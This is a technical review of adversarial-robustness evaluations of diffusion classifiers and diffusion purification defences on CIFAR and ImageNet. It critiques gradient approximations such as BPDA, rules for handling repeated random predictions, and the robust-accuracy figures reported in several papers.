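| DiffPure's original evaluation | Adjoint method | 71.29 |
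| Lee and Kim | Adjoint method | 74.38 |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened denoising process | 46.84 |
| Kang and colleagues | Segment-by-segment recomputation, extra loss | 45.31 |
| Chen and colleagues | Checkpointing | 44.53 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected checkpointing | 48.05 |
| Du and colleagues | BPDA | 80.39 |
| Du and colleagues | Checkpointing | 45.69 |

The evaluations differ in the downstream classifier, the number of attack steps and the test images, so gaps of two or three points mean little. But five groups with different code all got results between 44% and 49%, so the original figure was very likely much too high.

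Individual figures are less certain. Chen and colleagues also give DiffPure's ℓ∞ accuracy as 43.75% and as 53.52% elsewhere in their paper. For the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, they report 72.65% in one place and 55.47% in another, both with a clean accuracy of 90.97%.

Measured accuracy depends on the choice of attack as well as on the gradients. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 17 points more than under PGD with EOT, so they recommend PGD with EOT for testing purification defences. But Du and colleagues got almost the same result from ordinary PGD as from the version in AutoAttack that adapts its step size, when both averaged over 20 noise draws. AutoAttack may therefore have done worse because its gradients were noisy, not because of how it updates the image.

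Kassis and colleagues describe how checkpointing can go wrong when a software library rounds the time steps, because the code may then run the network at slightly different noise levels during the backward pass. Some code also uses too few noise draws, because standard attack software purifies copies of an image one at a time. For guided purifiers, which steer the denoising towards the original image, earlier code left out some of the ways the image affects the result.

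Correcting these errors made existing attacks much stronger. Kassis and colleagues used their own gradient code to rerun DiffHammer, a 2024 attack designed for purification defences. They counted an image as robust only if ten purified copies were all classified correctly. On this measure, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 22.66% to 10.16% under DiffHammer and from 33.79% to 15.63% under DiffAttack.

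With correct gradients, the special loss in DiffAttack helped little or not at all. When DiffPure chose the label by majority vote over ten purified copies, it kept 39.45% accuracy with or without the loss. In one ImageNet test, adding the loss weakened the attack, leaving 42.21% accuracy instead of 32.81%. This suggests that incorrect gradients had been a bigger obstacle than vanishing ones.

### Defences that follow a gradient themselves

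The largest corrections were for defences that compute gradients to clean the image. Attacking such a defence exactly means differentiating those gradients, which requires second derivatives that standard software computes only if the user asks for them.

MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues attribute this figure to an error in the attack's gradient calculation. The guidance is itself a gradient, so without second derivatives the attack had almost no information about how the input affected the output. With the correct calculation, accuracy fell to 25.78% when 128 purified copies voted on the label, and to 2.73% when all 128 had to be classified correctly.

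Du and colleagues tested a purifier based on an energy-based model. It takes up to 1,500 small steps that lower the image's energy, adding random noise at each step. They first retrained the model with smoother activation functions so that they could compute accurate gradients. The retrained model had 49.80% robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT, but only 6.08% under an attack using exact gradients. Both attacks used the retrained model, so the retraining cannot explain the drop.

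Likelihood maximisation, the pre-processing step in Chen and colleagues' full defence, also moves an image along a gradient to lower an energy, here the unconditional denoising error. It takes only five steps, so BPDA may be a much better approximation for it than for the energy-based purifier. But BPDA can badly overestimate the robustness of this type of defence, as it did for that purifier.

The plain diffusion classifier's network runs are independent, so gradients do not have to pass through a long chain of denoising steps and AutoAttack can use them directly. The main experiments in the four re-evaluations, by Lee and Kim, Kang and colleagues, Kassis and colleagues, and Du and colleagues, test neither diffusion classifiers nor likelihood maximisation. The size of the corrections for purification is therefore weak evidence of how far a diffusion classifier's scores might fall.

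### Does the attack fool the diffusion model or the classifier behind it?

Chen and colleagues observed that attacks on DiffPure work because some of the perturbation remains after purification and fools the ordinary classifier, not because the diffusion model produces an image of another class. If this is right, replacing that classifier with a diffusion classifier would remove the weak part of the defence.

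Kassis and colleagues argue the opposite. They present a theorem that an ordinary attack using gradients passed back through the purifier mainly targets the diffusion model and makes it produce images from an "adversarial distribution". If so, a diffusion classifier might have the same weakness, because it relies on the same kind of network.

The theorem does not show how much of the damage occurs in the diffusion model. It treats the network's weights as if they depended on the image, but the weights stay fixed during an attack. The proof sketch establishes only that the attack's gradient takes the whole purification process into account, which would be true of any differentiable pre-processing step. A direct test would be to show the purified images to people, or to a classifier that the attack did not target. If they still recognised the correct object, the fault would lie mostly with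 the original classifier.

### When the same image gets different labels

A random defence can give different predictions for the same image, so its robust accuracy depends on how the test handles repeated predictions. Suppose a defence makes ten independent predictions for the same attacked image. The table gives the chance that the attack succeeds under two rules for handling those predictions.

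| Chance that one prediction is wrong | At least one of 10 wrong | At least 6 of 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 97% | 5% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 85% |

Kassis and colleagues found that such rules gave very different accuracies. Under their standard attack with exact gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 17.19% if all ten predictions had to be correct and 39.45% if the majority decided.

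The stricter rule makes sense if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, as with a spam filter. It also penalises any randomised classifier that is slightly unreliable. The deep Bayes classifier would have failed this test on many clean images because its scores are noisy. A fair comparison has to apply the same rule to clean and attacked images. DiffPure's clean accuracy was still 89.06% when all ten predictions had to be correct.

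A test can also make a defence look *less* robust than it is. Many attacks check the prediction after every step and stop at the first error. If an image has a 3% chance of being misclassified at each check, an attack that makes no progress still has a 95% chance of finding an error within 100 checks.

Du and colleagues avoid this problem by separating the attack from the final test. They save each attacked image, then classify it again using the average output over 50 new purifications. On images from DiffAttack, DiffPure's accuracy in this test was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% that Kang and colleagues had reported for the same type of downstream classifier. Du and colleagues' own attack reduced accuracy to 42.75% in the same test. Kang and colleagues' figure was close to this partly because of how they counted successful attacks.

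Repeating the final test also makes results more stable. Du and colleagues ran the same experiment three times on 60 images. Accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification per image, and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50. Repetition reduces only the variation from the defence's randomness. With so few images, the choice of images still adds a sampling error of about six points.

Voting does not protect against every kind of attack. Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, and it reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3% even with a majority vote over 128 copies. This attack limits the changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance, so the result is not directly comparable with the others.

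### What the usual checks can miss

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence may depend on obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without gradients do better than white-box attacks.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Accuracy does not fall to zero when the attacker can change the image without limit.
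- Allowing larger changes does not help the attacker.

If a test finds any of these signs, something is probably wrong with the attack, but the absence of all five does not prove that the gradients are good. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in which a defence passes the checklist even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from obfuscated gradients.

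DiffPure's early results passed two checks but still overstated its robustness. In the tests of Kang and colleagues, the white-box adjoint attack was stronger, as it should be, than two attacks that need no gradients. It left DiffPure with 70.64% accuracy, while Square Attack and SPSA left it with about 83%. The adjoint attack also became stronger when allowed larger changes, with accuracy falling from 82.81% at 4/255 to 70.64% at 8/255. Better gradients lowered accuracy by more than 20 further points.

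Measuring the gradients' size and consistency has a similar limitation. Chen and colleagues use both measurements to argue that their defence does not obfuscate gradients. These measurements can rule out vanishing or very noisy gradients, but a gradient from BPDA can have a normal size, stay nearly the same on every run, and still point in the wrong direction.

### What a convincing test would contain

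For a diffusion classifier, or a defence that includes one, a convincing test would need the following:

- **Exact gradients through every step,** including any encoder or pre-processing. The testers should compare them with ordinary backpropagation on a version small enough to fit in memory. Du and colleagues checked that theirs agreed to within about one part in a million.
- **Enough noise draws and attack steps.** Doubling either number should no longer lower the robust accuracy. The attack should use the full list of noise levels that the classifier uses.
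- **More than one loss.** At least one should still work when the classifier is almost certain of its answer.
- **Attacks designed for the particular defence.** A standard set of attacks may not target the defence's weakest component.
- **Attacks that do not use the defence's gradients.** These include random search and adversarial examples computed against other networks. If they succeed where the gradient attack fails, the gradients are unreliable.
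- **A control that ought to fail.** Chen and colleagues' multi-head network trained with cross-entropy is an example. It had no robustness although it used the same kind of random noise, so the randomness alone had not stopped the attack.
- **A separate final test.** The testers should save the attacked images and classify them repeatedly with new noise. They should report the accuracy for a single prediction, for a majority vote and for the worst of several predictions, with clean accuracy measured in the same way.
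- **Enough images, with a margin of error.** At 50% accuracy, a sample of 512 images gives a standard error of 2.2 points, and 64 images give 6.3 points.
- **Public code and attacked images,** so that a group with no stake in the defence can repeat the test and try to improve the attack.

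## Measured robustness of the plain diffusion classifier

In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a diffusion classifier with no pre-processing, using 512 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images. The classifier labelled 479 correctly before the attack, 184 under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and 394 under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The table compares these results, in percent, with three adversarially trained networks from the same paper. The last column is for StAdv, an attack that distorts the shapes in an image.

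| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | ℓ2 at 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| Network trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| Network trained on ℓ2 attacks | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 |
| Network trained on perceptual attacks | 75.59 | 47.07 | 64.06 | 39.65 |

The first two adversarially trained networks are large WideResNets, a standard convolutional design, trained partly on images generated by a diffusion model. The third is much smaller and was trained to resist image changes that are small by a measure of visual similarity.

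Ordinary training gives almost no protection at these limits. In Chen and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 78.13% to zero. The diffusion classifier, which was also not trained on attacks, kept 35.94%. That is a large improvement, but only about half the accuracy that the ℓ∞-trained network keeps.

With 512 images, the standard errors are 2.1 points for the diffusion classifier's ℓ∞ score, 1.9 for its ℓ2 score, and 2.0 for both scores of the ℓ∞-trained network. If we treat the samples as independent, the diffusion classifier's 35-point deficit under ℓ∞ is about 12 standard errors of the difference, and its 7-point lead under ℓ2 is about 2.6. The lead is probably not due to chance, but it is far less certain than the deficit.

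The 512 images also seem representative. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports 93.25% clean accuracy, 70.69% under ℓ∞ attack and 69.78% under ℓ2 attack for what is apparently the same ℓ∞-trained network. All three figures are within a quarter of a point of Chen and colleagues' results.

The diffusion classifier's lead under ℓ2 depends on which network it is compared with. The network trained on ℓ2 attacks beats it by 8 points under ℓ2 and by 17 under ℓ∞, the two standard threat models. That network also has higher clean accuracy and needs about a thousandth of the computation.

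The diffusion classifier's two scores may differ partly because the ℓ∞ limit allows changes of much greater Euclidean length. The classifier compares squared Euclidean errors and was not trained specifically to resist ℓ∞ changes. Schott and colleagues' ABS classifier, which also relies on Euclidean distances, had the same weakness on handwritten digits. But Chen and colleagues report only one limit per threat model, so their figures cannot separate the effect of a change's length from that of its shape.

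### An odd result on CIFAR-100

Chen and colleagues repeated the ℓ∞ test on 128 images from CIFAR-100. The plain classifier scored 79.69% on clean images and 39.06% under attack, with standard errors of 3.6 and 4.3 points. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison scored 42.67% under attack. The gap between the two scores under attack is smaller than one standard error, so the test doesn't show which classifier is more robust.

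The two classifiers were probably not tested on the same images either. The network's score of 42.67% presumably comes from a larger test, since no whole number of correct answers out of 128 gives that percentage (54 would give 42.19% and 55 would give 42.97%).

Surprisingly, the diffusion classifier's robust accuracy was 3 points higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. With 100 classes, the attacker has 99 wrong labels to aim at instead of 9, and the robust accuracy of comparable adversarially trained networks is 28 points lower on CIFAR-100. The standard error of the 3-point difference is 4.8 points, so the diffusion classifier's true accuracy may have fallen a little, but a fall of 28 points is very unlikely. The diffusion classifier may handle many similar classes unusually well, or the attack may have worked less well on CIFAR-100, for which Chen and colleagues report no separate check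 of the attack.

### The spatial attack that changed nothing

StAdv moves the contents of an image instead of adding to its pixel values. The attacker chooses a small displacement for every pixel. Each pixel takes its colour from the displaced position in the original image, blending neighbouring pixels if that position falls between them. Gradient steps adjust the displacements until the label changes. The result can look like a photograph seen through slightly uneven glass. Chen and colleagues used 100 steps and a limit of 0.05 on the distortion.

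This attack defeated the ℓ∞-trained network on all but 15 of the 512 images. The diffusion classifier's accuracy was exactly the same as on clean images, so the attack apparently changed none of its correct labels. Sampling error cannot explain this, because an attack that fails on all 479 correctly classified images has a true success rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

Much of the case for the plain diffusion classifier depends on its result against StAdv. Averaged over all three attacks, the classifier scores 68.81%, compared with 50.26% for the best adversarially trained network. Without StAdv, its average falls to 56.4%, below the ℓ∞-trained network's 70.3%.

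The classifier may really be this robust. A slightly warped ship still has the colours and textures of a ship, so a model of what ships look like should still assign it a high probability. The two WideResNets, by contrast, learned to resist changes to pixel values, and a small shift can change the values near an edge by far more than 8/255. If this explanation is right, StAdv is the kind of unforeseen attack that generative classifiers should handle well.

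The other possibility is that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist. The gradients are probably not the cause, since AutoAttack used them to change 295 correct labels under the ℓ∞ limit. The attack's settings are a more likely cause. The original version of StAdv balances two goals, changing the label and keeping the displacements of neighbouring pixels similar. If a classifier's outputs are on a much smaller scale than those of the networks the attack was tuned for, the second goal can dominate, and the attack hardly changes the image. This could easily happen with a diffusion classifier, because its output scale depends on the chosen temperature and weights.

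Another result in the same paper makes it more plausible that the attack itself failed. When Chen and colleagues placed their pre-processing step in front of an ordinary network, StAdv reduced the number of correct labels only from 450 to 448. That step can change each colour value by at most 8/255, which seems too little to straighten a warped image.

Several simple tests could tell the two explanations apart:

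- **Increase the limit.** With strong enough distortion nobody could recognise the object, so accuracy has to fall. If it stays at 93.55%, the attack is not working.
- **Measure the distortion.** The attacked images should differ visibly from the originals. If they are almost identical, the attack never got started.
- **Follow the errors.** The gap between the denoising error for the correct label and the smallest error for a wrong one should shrink during the attack, even on images that keep their label.
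- **Borrow distortions.** Testers could compute the displacements on an adversarially trained network, where the attack works, and apply the same displacements to the diffusion classifier's images. They could also try thousands of random ones.

Chen and colleagues report only the final accuracies. Without such a test, the 93.55% is weak evidence of robustness to spatial changes and a poor basis for an average.

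### What the gradient measurements rule out

Chen and colleagues made two measurements to check that their classifiers do not merely obfuscate gradients. The first measured how random the gradients are. They computed the gradient ten times for each of 100 images, with new noise each time, and compared the results in pairs. The average cosine similarity was about 98.48%, an angle of 10 degrees between two gradients. By the same measure, DiffPure's gradients were more than 640 times as random.

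A similarity of 98.48% means the random part of a gradient is about 12% as long as the constant part. If both parts are roughly normally distributed over the pixels, a single computation gives the correct sign for about 96% of them, so averaging over more draws can add little. This agrees with a small test, on 64 images, of the full defence, which includes the pre-processing. Its robust accuracy was 68.75% whether the attack averaged 1, 5 or 10 draws.

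The plain diffusion classifier has much less randomness than the diffusion-based defences evaluated in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), so its measured robustness is also less likely to fall when testers control the random noise. With the noise controlled, the estimated robust accuracy of those defences fell to 16.8%, from about 46% in earlier tests with averaged gradients.

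The second measurement is the size of the gradients, because an attack cannot follow gradients that have shrunk to zero. The diffusion classifier's average absolute gradient per input value was $8.2\times10^{-6}$, within the range of $6.6\times10^{-6}$ to $1.1\times10^{-5}$ measured for four adversarially trained networks. These values are small but far above the point where computer arithmetic rounds them to zero.

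It isn't clear, though, which classifier the second measurement describes, because Chen and colleagues label it only "Ours" and name no dataset. They also used the four networks in an experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, where they tested only the full defence. A minority of images may also have vanishing gradients that don't show up in the average. And since the gradient's size depends on the temperature, a value close to another network's is weak evidence of how easy the classifier is to attack.

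Neither measurement shows that the gradient leads the attacker to an adversarial example. A steady gradient of normal size can lead to a small local maximum of the loss, where the attack gets stuck even though a wrong label lies just beyond it. The best evidence against this problem is that the same type of attack defeated the multi-head network trained with cross-entropy, though the loss of a network trained to denoise could have more local maxima.

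The scores of 35.94% and 76.95% are thus reasonable estimates of robustness, but they are upper bounds. If a stronger attack lowered them, the deficit under ℓ∞ would grow, and the lead over the ℓ∞-trained network under ℓ2 could disappear.

### Stable Diffusion and borrowed attacks

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) uses 1,024 CIFAR-10 images to test a classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2.0. To save computation, the classifier compares all ten labels at 50 noise levels, drops the five with the largest errors, and compares the rest at 500 levels. Its accuracy on unattacked images was 89.44%, close to the 88.5% that Li and colleagues had measured with the same model.

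The paper's experiments tested the diffusion classifier on adversarial images computed on a separate ResNet-50. This is a transfer attack, although the abstract refers to "heavy white-box attacks and strong adaptive attacks". The attack uses no gradients through Stable Diffusion, exact or approximate, so there were none to average over noise draws. It also never targets the encoder that compresses the image.

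All the attacks in the table limited the perturbation to 0.05. Under ℓ∞ this is about 13 brightness levels, more than the usual 8. Under ℓ2 it is a tenth of the usual 0.5. FGSM takes a single gradient step, and PGD took 40. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | FGSM, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ∞ | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | AutoAttack, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.77 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 37.52 |
| ViT-B/16 | 23.69 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.42 |
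| Stable Diffusion classifier | 50.17 | 42.30 | 79.52 | 81.18 |
| Stable Diffusion classifier, fine-tuned | – | 70.02 | 82.81 | 86.05 |

The untuned classifier does much worse under PGD than under AutoAttack with the same limit. This can happen in a transfer attack, because the images that best fool a ResNet-50 may not be the ones that best fool Stable Diffusion. It would be strange in a direct attack, because AutoAttack contains improved versions of PGD. The 79.52% therefore measures how well AutoAttack's images transfer and is not comparable with Chen and colleagues' 35.94%.

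Some of the other results are hard to explain. The single-step attack reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16 more than that of the ResNet-50 used to compute it. The diffusion classifier also lost eight points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 to changes with an ℓ2 length of 0.05 that were computed against another network, even though a change of that size, spread evenly over an image, alters each value by less than a quarter of a brightness step.

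The PGD result is the most informative one for the untuned classifier. PGD images computed against an unrelated network reduced its accuracy from 89.44% to 42.30%. An attacker who could also use the classifier's own gradients should do at least as well, so 42.30% is an upper bound on its robust accuracy at this perturbation limit.

The main attraction of diffusion classifiers is that they don't need training on attacked images, but the fine-tuned version gives this up. For each attacked image, its training lowers the denoising error under the caption with the correct label, but does nothing to raise the errors under wrong labels. The training uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to them.

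Fine-tuning raised accuracy under PGD from 42.30% to 70.02%, while ordinary networks with adversarial training reached between 39.72% and 45.77% in the same comparison. But the final version was trained for only 200 steps with four images each, and *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* stopped there because accuracy on attacked test images peaked at that point. After 3,000 steps, accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack was lower than before fine-tuning. Selecting the best of several versions on the test data somewhat inflates the published scores, and the lack of a direct attack is a much bigger problem. The tests do show that Stable Diffusion can learn to ignore one particular kind of perturbation.

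### Newer tests and the present yardstick

There are still few direct tests of plain diffusion classifiers. In their 2026 survey of earlier work, Huang and colleagues still cite Chen and colleagues for the claim that these classifiers resist attack. They add that the computation required limits full evaluation on datasets such as ImageNet.

Recent experiments have instead examined the features inside diffusion models. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains small classifiers on these features and reports good robustness without adversarial training. Huang and colleagues tested a 2025 method of this type, by Yagoda and colleagues, and found that its robust accuracy fell substantially when the attack averaged gradients over the random noise. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of a frozen diffusion model and kept the noise fixed, so that randomness could not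 hinder the attack. This classifier withstood small changes better than an ordinary network but was much less robust than an adversarially trained one.

These feature classifiers do not compare denoising errors between labels, so they are not diffusion classifiers. But like the plain diffusion classifier under ℓ∞ attack, they do better than ordinarily trained classifiers and much worse than adversarially trained ones.

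Adversarial training has also improved since Chen and colleagues made their comparison. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. The fifth-ranked model appears to be the ℓ∞-trained network from Chen and colleagues' table. The highest robust accuracy in Bunzel's comparison of the leaderboard's models is 75.28%, more than twice the plain diffusion classifier's. The leaderboard uses the full test set of 10,000 images, but a 39-point gap is far too large to be due to the choice of images.

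The diffusion classifier's lead under ℓ2 has also shrunk. Huang and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ℓ∞ attacks while also training its internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model. It reached 95.13% clean accuracy, 72.03% under ℓ∞ and 73.68% under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, although its training included no ℓ2 attacks. The plain diffusion classifier's ℓ2 accuracy of 76.95% is only about 1.7 standard errors higher.

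Huang and colleagues' transformer also trained on 50 million images generated by EDM, the family of diffusion models that Chen and colleagues used for their classifier. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, EDM models have so far been more useful for generating training images than as classifiers.

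## Raising the input's likelihood before classifying it

The plain diffusion classifier keeps only 35.94% accuracy under the standard ℓ∞ attack. Chen and colleagues raised this to 75.67%, mainly by adjusting each image slightly before classifying it, a step they call likelihood maximisation. They call the combined method the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). However, they measured the 75.67% using an attack with approximate gradients, and results from other groups suggest that such attacks can make this kind of defence look much more robust than it is.

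### Why adjust the image first

On attacked images, the trained model's denoising error was much larger than the optimal model's. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's density may be inaccurate on these images, or that the gap between the log-likelihood and its lower bound may be large. They therefore move the image to a nearby point where the error is smaller.

This step lowers the unconditional error, which raises the lower bound on $\log p(x)$. Lowering the error under the correct label would be better, but that label is not yet known. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacked image usually lies close to a real image of its true class, so moving it towards higher $p(x)$ will probably raise $p(x\mid y)$ for the true label $y$ as well.

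The example with 101 numbers shows how this could work. The attack leaves the informative number at 0.15 and the other 100 at −0.05, and the classifier with stray weights picks the wrong label. Suppose we first maximise the exact unconditional density, changing each number by at most 0.05. The uninformative numbers return to 0, where their density peaks. The informative number rises to 0.20, because the nearer class centre is at +1. This restores the original input, so the log-odds return to 1.6.

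Raising the likelihood can't correct every attacked input. If the informative number starts at 0.03, the attacker can lower it to −0.02. The nearer class centre is then the one at −1, so the step moves the number further in the wrong direction, to −0.07.

Raising the input's likelihood helps only if the unconditional model is accurate where the classifier is wrong. This is plausible because learning the differences between classes does little to improve the likelihood a model is trained to maximize.

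Some evidence counts against the premise that attacked images are improbable under the model. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) estimated unconditional likelihoods for 512 ImageNet photographs and for copies attacked to fool CLIP. Even EDM, the type of diffusion model used in RDC, hardly separated the two groups. But this result doesn't rule out the argument, because photographs differ so much in likelihood that the groups could overlap even if every attacked copy were less probable than its original.

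### The algorithm

Likelihood maximisation resembles a PGD attack, except that it lowers a loss instead of raising it and needs no label:

1. Start from the input, $\hat x = x$, with the momentum $m$ set to zero.
2. Draw one noise level and one noise array at random, and compute the gradient $g$ of the weighted unconditional denoising error at $\hat x$.
3. Divide $g$ by the sum of its absolute values and subtract the result from $m$.
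4. Add $0.1\,m$ to $\hat x$.
5. Clip any number that is more than 8/255 from its value in the input back to that limit.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been five updates, then pass $\hat x$ to the diffusion classifier.

The momentum keeps all earlier gradients at full weight, which partly averages out the random choice of noise level. The limit is meant to stop the image from moving into another class. In tests on 100 images, robust accuracy first rose and then fell as Chen and colleagues increased the limit. Since the attacker can also change each number by 8/255, the image that reaches the classifier can differ from the clean original by up to 16/255 per number.

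The published step size probably isn't the one the code uses. It divides by the sum over 3,072 numbers, which makes the updates so small that all five together could change a number by only about an eighth of a brightness step on average. The limit of 8/255 would then hardly ever matter, yet changing it changed the results. If the code instead divides by, say, the average absolute value, most numbers would reach the limit in the first update.

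### Results on three datasets

The table gives accuracy in percent on the same 512 CIFAR-10 images as before. The published RDC uses the faster multi-head network.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | ℓ2 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 |
| Likelihood maximisation, then an ordinary network | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 |
| RDC, multi-head network | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 |
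| RDC, ordinary diffusion network | 88.18 | 80.07 | 84.76 |
| Network trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 |
| Network trained on ℓ2 attacks | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 |

RDC's ℓ∞ score has a standard error of 1.9 points. Its lead of 4.77 points over the ℓ∞-trained network is about 1.7 standard errors of the difference if we treat the samples as independent. Adversarially trained networks have since reached similar scores, with the best one in Bunzel's comparison at 75.28%. Under ℓ2, RDC does no better than the network trained on ℓ2 attacks. However, no single adversarially trained network in the table matches RDC under both limits.

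Most of the gain under ℓ∞ comes from the pre-processing. An ordinary network with likelihood maximisation in front of it reaches 71.68%, and replacing that network with the multi-head diffusion classifier adds only four points. Other pre-processing helps too. The diffusion classifier reached 69.92% when Chen and colleagues put DiffPure's noising and denoising in front of it.

The adjustment also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 93.55% to 88.18% with the ordinary diffusion network.

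On CIFAR-100, RDC correctly classified 80.47% of 128 clean images and 53.12% under attack (standard error 4.4 points). Accuracy under attack was 39.06% for the plain diffusion classifier and 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network.

The third dataset was Restricted ImageNet, with 256 images and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, half the usual limit. RDC scored 87.50% on clean images and 58.40% under attack. The best adversarially trained network scored 86.72% and 56.64%. The 1.76-point gap under attack is smaller than RDC's standard error of 3.1 points. RDC was at a disadvantage here because it scored each of the nine broad classes using only one of the ImageNet classes in it, whereas the other methods averaged over all of them.

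### How Chen and colleagues attacked RDC

An exact attack needs second derivatives. Chen and colleagues avoided them by using BPDA, calculating gradients as if the whole adjustment left the image unchanged. They fed these gradients to AutoAttack and also tried several other attacks. The table shows the results under the ℓ∞ limit. The last row uses only 64 images.

| Maximisation steps | Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
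|---|---|---|
| 5 | BPDA (default) | 75.67 |
| 5 | Lagrange attack | 77.54 |
| 5 | Feature matching | 90.04 |
| 5 | Feature matching with the usual losses | 86.72 |
| 1 | BPDA | 69.92 |
| 1 | Exact gradients | 69.53 |
| 5 | BPDA, averaging 1, 5 or 10 noise draws | 68.75 each time |

The Lagrange attack looks for adversarial images that likelihood maximisation would leave alone because their unconditional error is already low. It minimises

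$$\log p(y\mid x) + l\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,\sigma}\left[w_\sigma\|\hat\varepsilon(x_\sigma,\sigma)-\varepsilon\|^2\right],$$

where $y$ is the correct label. Chen and colleagues tried $l = 0$, 1 and 10, and counted the attack as successful if any of the three worked. It was slightly weaker than the default attack, so the extra term seems to have found few images that the usual losses missed.

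Feature matching alters an image to make its class scores match those of a clean image from another class. Its results are weak evidence about RDC's robustness. On its own, it left accuracy slightly above the clean accuracy of 89.85%, so it hardly worked. Adding it to the usual losses left accuracy 11 points higher than the default attack did, which suggests that the added loss weakened the attack.

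The most important check compares BPDA with exact gradients. Their results differed by only two images out of 512, and Chen and colleagues conclude that BPDA is good enough for testing RDC. However, they could make this comparison only with a single maximisation step, because second derivatives need so much memory.

That single-step version scores 69.53%, slightly below the ℓ∞-trained network's 70.90%. RDC leads only with five steps, where its score depends on BPDA, an approximation whose errors can grow with each step. If the true derivative of each step in some direction is 1.5, treating it as 1 underestimates the overall derivative by a factor of 1.5 after one step and 7.6 after five.

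The clipping may explain why the two gradients agreed so well. If a number reaches the limit, its new value is the old value plus or minus 8/255, and the exact derivative of that is 1, as BPDA assumes. But a slight change to the image could still make the step push the number the other way. Neither gradient reflects such a reversal, so both could miss the same adversarial examples. AutoAttack's random search could find some of them, but Chen and colleagues don't report its results separately.

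For the five-step version, several tests are still missing:

- exact gradients through all five steps, averaged over many noise draws;
- a smooth replacement for the clipping when computing gradients;
- adversarial images computed against other networks;
- repeated predictions for each attacked image, since the adjustment is random.

Memory no longer has to prevent the first of these, since Du and colleagues have computed exact gradients through much longer purifiers. An attacker could also use Chen and colleagues' formula, which gives the gradient of the denoising error without derivatives of the network. The attack would then need only first derivatives, and it would approximate each step much more closely than BPDA does.

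*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), which re-examined defences that adapt while classifying, had already raised a similar concern. It notes that the strongest reported attack on an older score-based purifier used BPDA unnecessarily. That purifier moves the image in the direction given by a score network, so ordinary backpropagation can compute its gradient.

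### What better gradients did to similar defences

In *DiffHammer*, another group (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) attacked likelihood maximisation itself, placed in front of an ordinary classifier. They compared BPDA with PGD, which used gradients passed back through the purification, and averaged both over noise draws. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

| Attack | Average over repeated predictions | All ten predictions correct |
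|---|---|---|
| None | 87.77 | 74.61 |
| BPDA | 69.57 | 38.67 |
| PGD | 40.55 | 20.90 |

BPDA overstated the average accuracy by at least 29 points, even though the limit was only half the usual one. The adjustment is also unreliable on clean images, about a quarter of which got at least one wrong label in ten predictions. These figures show that BPDA is not a reliable test of the pre-processing step that provides most of RDC's gain, but they don't measure RDC's robustness, because a diffusion classifier may respond differently from an ordinary one.

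One reason may be that diffusion purifiers alter images strongly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG compression barely change clean images, while diffusion-based purifiers make larger, structured changes. BPDA's assumption therefore fits blurring and compression much better. Likelihood maximisation can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, but even a small adjustment can have a derivative far from 1.

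Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, explain how this problem can arise by accident. For a purifier that takes gradient steps of size $\eta$ on a loss $L$, the derivative of one update is

$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t} = I - \eta\,\nabla^2 L(z_t).$$

With the default software settings, the second term is lost, and the attack uses the identity $I$ for every step, just as BPDA does.

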